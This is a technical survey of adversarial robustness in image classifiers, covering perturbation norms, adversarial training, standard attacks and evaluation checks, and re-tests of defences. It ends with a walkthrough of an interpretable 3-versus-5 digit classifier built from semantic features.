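# Adversarial robustness of interpretable classifiers trained without adversarial training

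## Adversarial examples, interpretable models and adversarial training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a picture of a handwritten digit to one of the digits 0 to 9. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Neural networks that classify ordinary pictures well can fail on nearly every picture that an attacker has altered, even when a person would hardly notice the change. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which an algorithm makes adversarial examples against the current network at every training step and the network learns from them.

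A smaller line of research seeks robustness (correct answers under such changes) through model design or mathematical proof. Some of this work uses models that a person can read. In *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, Satkiewicz (2024) presents a digit classifier with about 5,000 trainable parameters and claims "almost human-level" results under attack without adversarial training. Evaluating such a claim requires knowing how much the attacker may change the input and exactly what the training left out.

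### How large a change

Write an image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, its true class as y, and the classifier as f. Suppose that f(x) = y, so the classifier is right. An adversarial example is then an image x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The change δ has one entry per pixel. A norm, written ‖δ‖, measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Three norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed; it is not strictly a norm, but it is usually called one.

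A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

| Change to a 28 by 28 image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on all 784 pixels | 0.3 | 8.4 | 784 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 pixels from black to white | 1 | 8.4 | 70 |

An attacker with an L2 budget of 8.4 could turn 70 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke on a digit. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can change every pixel, but not by enough to turn any of them from black to white. Robustness in one norm is therefore no evidence of robustness in another, and a budget is meaningful only when its norm is given.

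Perturbation budgets also have an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which makes correct classification impossible. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so ink and background remain distinguishable.

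Norms are convenient but match human judgement only roughly. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel doesn't change its meaning, but it produces a large δ in every norm. *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) mentions other changes an attacker might make, such as rotations, translations and smooth deformations, and adds that the right set of changes depends on the application. Most published numbers still refer to L∞ or L2.

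### Two datasets and two accuracies

MNIST contains 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, and its customary L∞ budget is 0.3. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 colour photographs, also in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, and its customary L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker can therefore change each pixel roughly ten times as much on MNIST, yet MNIST is still by far the easier of the two. Satkiewicz's main results use only the MNIST images of 3 and 5, which he chose because attacks often make classifiers confuse that pair.

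Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks (AutoAttack), lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

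Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, because the attack can miss adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy under a 40-step attack, but the same network kept 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts. A proof instead gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which the proof shows that no change within the budget can succeed.

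### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the worst permitted change to one image, and the outer minimum is training on the results. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back inside the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. It then updates θ on the altered image as it would on an ordinary training example. Mądry and colleagues took 40 attack steps per image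 on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST this gave 98.8% clean accuracy and the 89.3% robust accuracy mentioned above. On CIFAR-10 it gave 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. Progress since then has been steady but has required a lot of compute. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that model first in June 2026.

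*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) incorrectly gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for a variant called MeanSparse, which it names as the most robust model. RobustBench also records 75.28%, but it ranks the model second based on the 73.10% measured under a stronger attack. Any alternative therefore has to reach about 74% on CIFAR-10.

### Why look for something else

The most obvious complaint about adversarial training is that it takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal step. Their best model, which classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels, trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict from the trend across their models that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Some methods need less compute, mostly because they use one attack step instead of ten,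 but they are prone to "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks. *SORA* (2026), which proposes one such method, still describes compute as a major barrier to adoption and argues that many supposedly fast methods need a lot of hidden compute for tuning.

Robust models also tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found them 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. Tsipras and colleagues use a toy problem to show why some loss may be unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the true class (+1 or −1) 70% of the time, and many weak features, each a random number whose mean is shifted slightly, by η, towards the true class. With 784 weak features, η = 0.11 is enough for the sign of their average to match the true class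 more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.22, can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean, which makes the same average wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 70% accurate with or without the attacker. More generally, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − p on this problem has robust accuracy of at most 7p/3. More training data does not help, because this limit follows from the data distribution itself. It is unclear whether photographs resemble the toy problem closely enough for the result to apply to them.

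Adversarial training can overfit in two ways. The model can adapt to the particular attack it trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step changes handled those but had no robustness against the multi-step attack. Their MNIST network, trained at a budget of 0.3, also lost accuracy sharply just beyond 0.3. The model can also overfit to the training images, which is called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while its results on the training images kept improving. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is worse at larger budgets. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, so the problem is not a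 strong reason to abandon adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched nearly all the refinements published up to then.

The lack of a guarantee is a more serious problem. If one could solve the inner maximization exactly, a small loss would prove that no permitted change to the training images fools the classifier. But the attack used in training finds a bad change, not necessarily the worst one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that confidence in the model's robustness falls further when the attack at test time differs from the one in training, and that robustness on the training sample may not carry over to new inputs.

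Adversarial training can also fail on small models. Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks of increasing size, starting with one that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers at the same size. They concluded that robustness needs considerably more capacity than clean accuracy does. A robust classifier with 5,000 parameters would be hard to reconcile with that conclusion, unless a well-chosen structure can substitute for size. Their experiment does not rule this out, because it used only generic convolutional networks.

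### Models a person can read

One way to make a classifier's decisions understandable is to apply a separate explanation method to the finished network, for example by marking the pixels that mattered most to an answer. The other is to build the model so that its own parts are easy to understand, which is what "interpretable by design" means. An explanation added afterwards can be wrong, and Satkiewicz cites work showing that such explanations are fragile and open to attack. It also leaves the network as vulnerable as it was before.

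Some classifiers are more interpretable by design than others. A linear classifier for MNIST has one weight per pixel for each class, and one can view these weights as an image. A shallow decision tree is a short list of threshold tests. A prototype classifier compares the input with stored or learned examples that one can look at. Many prototype classifiers, however, first pass the image through a conventional deep network and make the comparison on its output, so only the final step is readable. Satkiewicz objects that these models inherit the deep network's weakness along with its features. The objection is plausible, but he is also promoting a competing design.

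"Small" is relative too. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their trend lines had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, so the digit classifier is more than a thousand times smaller than the smallest of them. Satkiewicz's classifier is easier to read because about 3,200 of its parameters form eight patches of 20 by 20 pixels, each of which looks like a fragment of a digit. Small size alone does not make a model readable, since 5,000 arbitrary weights in an ordinary network are as opaque as 5 million. In practice, "readable" means that a person can inspect each part and say what input would activate it, and there is no agreed limit on the number of parameters.

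### What counts as "without adversarial training"

A model should count as trained without adversarial training if no step of its training searches for inputs that harm the current model's performance.

Noise augmentation, which adds random noise to training images, is clearly permitted. Satkiewicz's only augmentation was Gaussian noise with mean 0.05 and spread 0.25, applied 70% of the time. This noise is large, with an L2 size of about 7 if the spread is a standard deviation, but random noise and a chosen change of similar size have very different effects. In a linear classifier with the same weight w on all 784 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically moves the score by 0.25 × 28w = 7w, because most of the noise cancels out. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.3 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 0.3 × 784w, or about 235w.

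A classifier trained without adversarial training can still have a constrained architecture or selected inputs. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier in the standard way to distinguish the digits 5 and 7, using only the pixels that correlate strongly with the label. It was about as robust as an adversarially trained one. This is perhaps the simplest example of an interpretable model that is robust by design, though the task is very easy.

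*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that is not interpretable and was trained without attacks. The network is made of coupled oscillators, units that pull their neighbours towards a common state. Its robust accuracy is nominally above the leaderboard's best, but the network starts from a random state on each run and so requires a different version of the attack, and Habibi, Ziu and colleagues do not treat the leaderboard figures as directly comparable. The network also has lower clean accuracy than large adversarially trained networks, and its robustness drops sharply when the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two. Until other groups have attacked the network, the result is best treated as a promising claim about architecture.

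Certified training and worst-case tree splitting are borderline cases of training without adversarial training. Certified training computes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss and trains the model to lower it. Worst-case tree splitting, used for decision trees, scores each candidate threshold on the assumption that training examples within ε of it may fall on whichever side does more harm. Neither method runs an attack, but both optimise for the worst case, as adversarial training does, using a calculation instead of a search. One RobustBench entry trained this way, a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy. The last two figures are close upper and lower bounds on its true robust accuracy, but the training greatly reduced its clean accuracy. Such results are good evidence that robustness does not require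 attacks during training, but weak evidence that a readable design is robust by itself, because the training explicitly optimised for robustness.

Adding a component to an adversarially trained network does not qualify, which rules out the MeanSparse entry. Information about the attack can also leak in more subtly through model selection, when someone tries several designs and keeps the one that does best under attack, even if the training algorithm never uses the attack.

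## How robustness is tested by attack

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model, because a weak attack leaves accuracy high. Attacks differ mainly in whether they need the model's gradient, only its score for each class, or only its final answer. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this setting, based on the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

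### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L(x), gives for every pixel the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The one-step gradient sign method, usually abbreviated FGSM, computes it once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

For a linear classifier with two classes, no L∞ attack can do better than FGSM, because the harmful direction for each pixel is the same at every point. The loss of a neural network curves, so a direction that is harmful at x may be harmless a short distance away. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only attack. Its inventors meant it to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not to be a strong test. It is still useful as a minimum test. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen,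 2026) points out that a model that fails against FGSM isn't robust in any meaningful sense.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training. It recomputes the gradient after each step:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ))).

Here η is the step size and P is the projection back into the budget. In the L∞ norm, P clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. If a pixel starts at 0.2, with ε = 0.3 and η = 0.1, three upward steps bring it to 0.5, and P cancels a fourth. In the L2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, and P shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. Evaluators usually run PGD several times from random points within the budget, because a single run can get stuck.

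The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The L2 version of the attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0).

The second term is positive while the true class has the highest score, and it falls to zero once another class matches that score. The constant c weights misclassification against keeping the change small. The attack tries several values of c and keeps the smallest successful δ. It is best known for defeating defensive distillation, a training method that supposedly cut attack success to 0.5%. Khan and colleagues note that Carlini-Wagner succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

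### Using only the model's answers

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs neither gradients nor scores. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves gradually towards the original:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
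2. If the model still gets the image wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image only if the model gets it wrong. Otherwise go back and draw another random step.

The attack adjusts its step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed. It stops when the steps towards the original are close to zero.

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and one undefended network. The table shows their results, converted from squared distances per pixel to L2 lengths for a 784-pixel image. DeepFool, one of the gradient attacks, repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary.

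| Attack | Information used | Median L2 size of the change found |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient | 5.7 |
| DeepFool | gradient | 1.8 |
| Boundary Attack | final answer only | 1.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | gradient | 1.3 |

An evaluator using only FGSM would have judged this network more than four times as robust as Carlini-Wagner showed it to be. The Boundary Attack came close to the best result with far less information, but it needs many more queries to the model. Later work has reduced the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two candidate directions without first locating the exact class boundary along each.

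### AutoAttack

PGD has settings that an evaluator can get wrong, especially the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, the usual training loss. This version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and it then resumes from the best point so far.
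- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the true class and a target class.
- Square Attack, which uses scores but no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

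The DLR loss fixes a problem with cross-entropy. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers but can cause this problem. DLR divides the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any such multiplier cancels out. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with DLR. A two-class task has no third score, so anyone testing a classifier of 3s and 5s has to alter or omit this part of AutoAttack.

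Using a variety of attacks also matters because each one fails badly on some models. On another CIFAR-10 network, FAB failed to lower the clean accuracy of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

### What a surviving score means

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so a classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Adding attacks can lower this bound, but no number of failed attacks can guarantee that accuracy.

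Some attacks look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image x. Let d(x) be the size of that change, with d(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε. Papers often summarise d(x) by its median, which can rank models differently from robust accuracy. Suppose model A has smallest changes of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40 on five images, and model B has 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.28. Model B has the higher median, 0.25 against 0.20, but at a budget of 0.3 model A is still right on two of the five images and model B on none. A curve of accuracy against budget shows both the median and the robust accuracy at each budget, so it is more useful than either number alone.

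The smallest change found is also an optimistic figure, because a better attack may find a smaller one.

Testing robustness requires searching for failures, because random trials can miss rare ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it quickly.

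### Gradient masking

Suppose a classifier labels a single pixel "ink" if its value x is above 0.5 and "blank" otherwise. Its score is a step function, equal to 0 up to the threshold and 1 above it. The pixel's true class is "blank", its value is 0.4, and the attack may change it by at most 0.3. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so PGD starting from 0.4 adds η · sign(0) = 0 at every step and never moves. The classifier therefore appears robust however many steps PGD takes, although x = 0.51 is an adversarial example only 0.11 away.

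This is gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Random starting points help in this toy case because the attacker may choose any value from 0.1 to 0.7, and a third of that range lies above the threshold. But if the answer changes only when 20 such pixels all cross their thresholds, a random start succeeds with probability (1/3)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion.

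A better solution is to replace the step with a smooth slope when computing the gradient. The gradient then shows that all 20 pixels should get brighter, and the attack crosses every threshold within a few iterations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker still computes the model's answers with the real step. They found that using the slope for both computations worked much less well, and sometimes not at all.

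Interpretable models are prone to this problem because they use hard decisions, which make them easy to read. For example, a decision tree tests whether a pixel is above 0.5. Its output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But attackers don't need that gradient. *CARE* (2024), a study of whether combining several models makes them more robust, cites earlier work in which attackers easily evaded a tree ensemble using only its decisions.

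Maxima and minima cause a milder version of this problem. A nearest-prototype classifier uses the distance to the closest prototype of each class, so its gradient at a given image depends only on those prototypes. PGD may then push the image towards one wrong-class prototype when another would have been easier to reach. The same could happen with the semantic features in Satkiewicz's digit classifier, since each keeps the best match among several variations of a pattern. Surviving PGD is therefore weak evidence that such models are robust, though this doesn't mean they are fragile.

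Athalye and colleagues describe two further causes. When a model adds fresh randomness to each input, its gradient changes from run to run, so the attacker has to average it over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. When a model repeats a computation many times, its gradients can vanish or explode. The attacker then rewrites the search in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the whole loop.

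### Standard checks

Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both list signs that an attack has failed for some reason other than the model's robustness. Most of these signs are based on the idea that a stronger attacker should never do worse.

A large enough budget must drive even an excellent classifier's accuracy to zero, because with an L∞ budget of 1 the attacker can replace the image with any other image. A budget of 0.5 already limits accuracy, since the attacker can turn every image the same grey and the model can then be right on at most one class. If accuracy at 0.5 is still well above one class's share of the images, the attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the full curve of accuracy against budget, extended until the attack succeeds on every image.

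Attacks that use gradients should succeed at least as often as attacks that don't, since a white-box attacker has strictly more information. For the same reason, an attack with many steps should succeed more often than an attack with one. If 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD was stuck. Once an attack has converged, doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.

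Interpreting these signs takes some judgement. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth. One of the eight was Mądry and colleagues' network, which kept 90.57% accuracy under the gradient attacks and 88.56% under Square Attack. The two-point gap shows that the gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples, but the network is still clearly robust. A gap of 40 points would put its robustness in doubt.

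The most important requirement is an adaptive attack, which is designed to get around whichever parts of the particular defence could make a standard attack fail. For example, the evaluator replaces a threshold with a smooth function, or averages over a random component. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use, and add that passing every item on their checklist does not prove that an evaluation is sound.

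Khan and colleagues test prototype classifiers with three gradient-based attacks: FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Adding a gradient-free attack would be informative, because the nearest-prototype rule contains a minimum.

### What re-testing found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at one 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and one of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

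Croce and Hein ran a larger re-evaluation, using AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and for that one their result was within 0.03 percentage points of the published figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The largest drop was for an MNIST model, from a reported 64.25% to zero. They also tested nine randomised models, and all scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

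Most of the 49 models lost less than 10 points, though, and the most robust ones generally used some version of adversarial training. The re-evaluation therefore mainly weakens the robustness claims of alternatives to adversarial training, the category this report covers. One exception was the most robust MNIST model, which used certified training. It kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and had a proven lower bound of 93.32%.

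AutoAttack has since become the default test. RobustBench covered more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which uses an algorithm to choose the combination of attacks.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by planting adversarial examples for it to find. For each test image, they draw random points well inside the budget and a few points exactly at its limit. They replace only the model's last layer, training the new one to put the inner points in one class and the outer points in another. If it separates them perfectly, every outer point is an adversarial example. They then run the defence's original attack on the altered model, and the attack fails the test if it finds an adversarial example for fewer than 95% of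 the images. They also run a random search to check that the test is not so easy that guessing can pass it.

The original attacks failed for 11 of 13 published defences. For one defence, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time because a programming error let the model's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the error and using more PGD steps reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

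Later attacks had already broken most of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the rest, so all 13 evaluations were flawed. The figure of 11 out of 13 therefore measures how often the test detects a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. One evaluation that the test missed used a sound attack against the model's predicted class instead of the true class, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

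The test also suits some interpretable models better than others. It assumes a linear last layer, but Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to a classifier that picks the nearest of several class prototypes. They warn that it may be difficult or impossible to build for classifiers that model how likely an image is under each class.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) makes one of the strongest recent claims for robustness without adversarial training. Its model is an ordinary deep network and not interpretable by design, but attacks on it produce readable pictures. For example, pushing a blank image towards a class produces something resembling that class. The paper proposes an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which predicts that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

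The defence first turns each image into four copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and feeds all four to the network together. It then trains a separate linear classifier on each of the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected. A rule named CrossMax combines the layers' scores to keep one badly fooled layer from deciding the answer. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer now gives that class, and finally returns the third-highest remaining score for each class.

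Combining three such models gave about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both were measured at an L∞ budget of 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. The best adversarially trained models at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. The 72% figure came from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested CrossMax with some of its steps removed, and concluded that it very likely did not mask gradients.

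Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, caused mostly by the defence's randomness. In a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' test, the original attack found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues then adapted PGD to the defence one change at a time. They first attacked a copy of the model that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and tested the resulting images on the real model. Next, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Finally, they added more steps and changed the loss.

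| Attack (L∞, 8/255, 100 images) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

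The largest drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the final tuning came from removing CrossMax, a rule built from maxima and sorting. All the techniques were several years old. Unmodified AutoAttack had overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 percentage points.

The re-evaluation also had a serious error, which led its first version, in November 2024, to report accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explained the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could reach 160/255, or about 0.63 per pixel, which is enough to turn any image grey. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table above gives their corrected results. They now recommend saving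 the attacked images to disk and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the error immediately.

Fort also disputes how much can be concluded from the corrected numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the released code because the larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. Fort reports more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version under a correctly bounded adaptive attack. He calls this result preliminary, and it is still far below 48%. The 72% figure remains formally untested, but there is little reason to trust it because it relied on the same combining rule and the same kind of attack.

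His other objection is that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. At a lecture, he presented two attacked images. The model classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with it. This is weak evidence, because he showed only two images and the audience had to choose from a short list of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes in their own successful attacks were readable.

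Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also gave interpretable perturbations but had only low robustness under adaptive attack. This is strong evidence against treating readable gradients as a sign of robustness. Robust models often have readable gradients, but so can models that lose most of their accuracy to a well-designed attack.

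## A white-box digit classifier: design, results and ablations

The classifier in *Towards White Box Deep Learning* distinguishes 3s from 5s using four layers and about 4,800 parameters, and a person can inspect each layer and tell what it does. This makes it a more direct test of robustness by design than the model in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which is built around an ordinary deep network.

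### Semantic features

An ordinary network has to learn from examples that a digit moved sideways by one pixel is still the same digit. Satkiewicz instead builds his network from units that already contain a set of harmless variations, which he calls semantic features. A semantic feature has three parts:

- The base pattern f is a list of numbers, such as a small picture of a stroke.
- The parameter set P lists the permitted variations. Each element p stands for one of them, for example a particular angle.
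- The locality function L turns each p into a transformation L(p), for example "rotate by 10 degrees". Applying L(p) to the base pattern gives a varied pattern, L(p)(f), known as a pose.

The definition also requires every L(p) to be smooth and reversible. A semantic feature compares all its poses with the input d and keeps the best match:

SFmatch(d) = max over p in P of match(d, L(p)(f)).

For images, match multiplies the pose by the input pixel by pixel, adds the products and divides by the L2 length of the pose. Without the division, a transformation could score highest just by making the pattern larger. Suppose f is an upright stroke and P lets it lean left, stand upright or lean right. If these poses score 4, 6 and 9 on an image, the output is 9, and the highest-scoring pose shows that the stroke leans right.

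Training can adjust f and P, but the designer writes L by hand, using human knowledge to decide in advance which variations do not matter. Satkiewicz acknowledges this, arguing that every learning system needs built-in assumptions and that an architecture has to encode the meaning of its data more or less explicitly.

The same construction can express simple logic, such as the statement "A or B, and not C, and not D" for four yes-or-no inputs A, B, C and D. The base pattern is [1, 0, −1, −1], and P has two elements, one that leaves the 1 in first place and one that moves it to second place. If only A is true, the two poses score 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If only A and C are true, they score 0 and −1, so the output is 0. The maximum acts as an ordinary "or", since the output is also 1 when only A and B are true, although Satkiewicz describes it as an "exclusive or" because a real object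 is in only one pose at a time.

### One image through the four layers

Satkiewicz considers each MNIST pixel to be effectively on, off or undecided, even though its value can be anything from 0 to 1. The classifier therefore starts with a threshold layer, which applies a curve with two steep steps to every pixel. After training, values below 0.365 count as off and come out near −1, values above 0.556 count as on and come out near 1, and values between the two steps are undecided.

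The kernel layer then places a kernel, which is a small grid of weights, over each pixel and its neighbours. It multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products to get a response. The layer has two 5 by 5 kernels, each in 32 rotations spaced 11.25 degrees apart, so it computes 64 responses at every pixel. It keeps the largest, or zero if the largest is negative. The result is another 28 by 28 image, in which a pixel is bright only if it lies in a sufficiently bright and suitably shaped region.

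The stroke layer compares this image with eight patterns of 20 by 20 pixels, each in 32 poses. A pose is an affine transformation, a combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting specified by six numbers. These numbers are learned along with the patterns. Each pattern also has a rough location, because the same line can mean different things at the top and bottom of a digit. The layer makes 256 comparisons, keeps the score of the best pose for each pattern, and again replaces negative scores with zero. This reduces the image to eight numbers, a₁ to a₈.

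The rule layer turns these numbers into a score for each digit. With the learned weights, the scores are:

score for 3 = 1.07 · max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) − (0.78a₅ + 0.71a₆ + 0.80a₇ + 0.81a₈)

score for 5 = 1.05 · max(a₅, a₆, a₇, a₈) − (0.81a₁ + 0.76a₂ + 0.86a₃ + 0.80a₄).

In words, a 3 is an image that contains at least one of the first four strokes and none of the last four, and a 5 is the reverse. For example, if the match values are 6, 2, 1, 0 for the first four strokes and 1, 0, 2, 0 for the last four, the score for 3 is 6.42 − 2.38 = 4.04 and the score for 5 is 2.10 − 7.24 = −5.14. The classifier labels the image a 3, mainly because the first stroke matches well.

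| Layer | Learned parts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | positions, heights and steepness of the two steps | 8 |
| Kernels | two 5 by 5 grids | 50 |
| Strokes | eight 20 by 20 patterns, each with 32 poses | 3,200 + 1,536 |
| Rules | two lists of eight weights | 16 |

The total is 4,810, and more than 98% of it is in the stroke layer.

Some of this readability comes from the starting point. Satkiewicz initialised each rule with one weight of 0.4, three zeros and four weights of −0.1, already arranged as "any of these and none of those". Training changed the sizes of the weights but kept that arrangement. He therefore built in the logical form, so its readability after training is not a discovery about digits. The stroke patterns are better evidence, because the design did not specify what they should look like.

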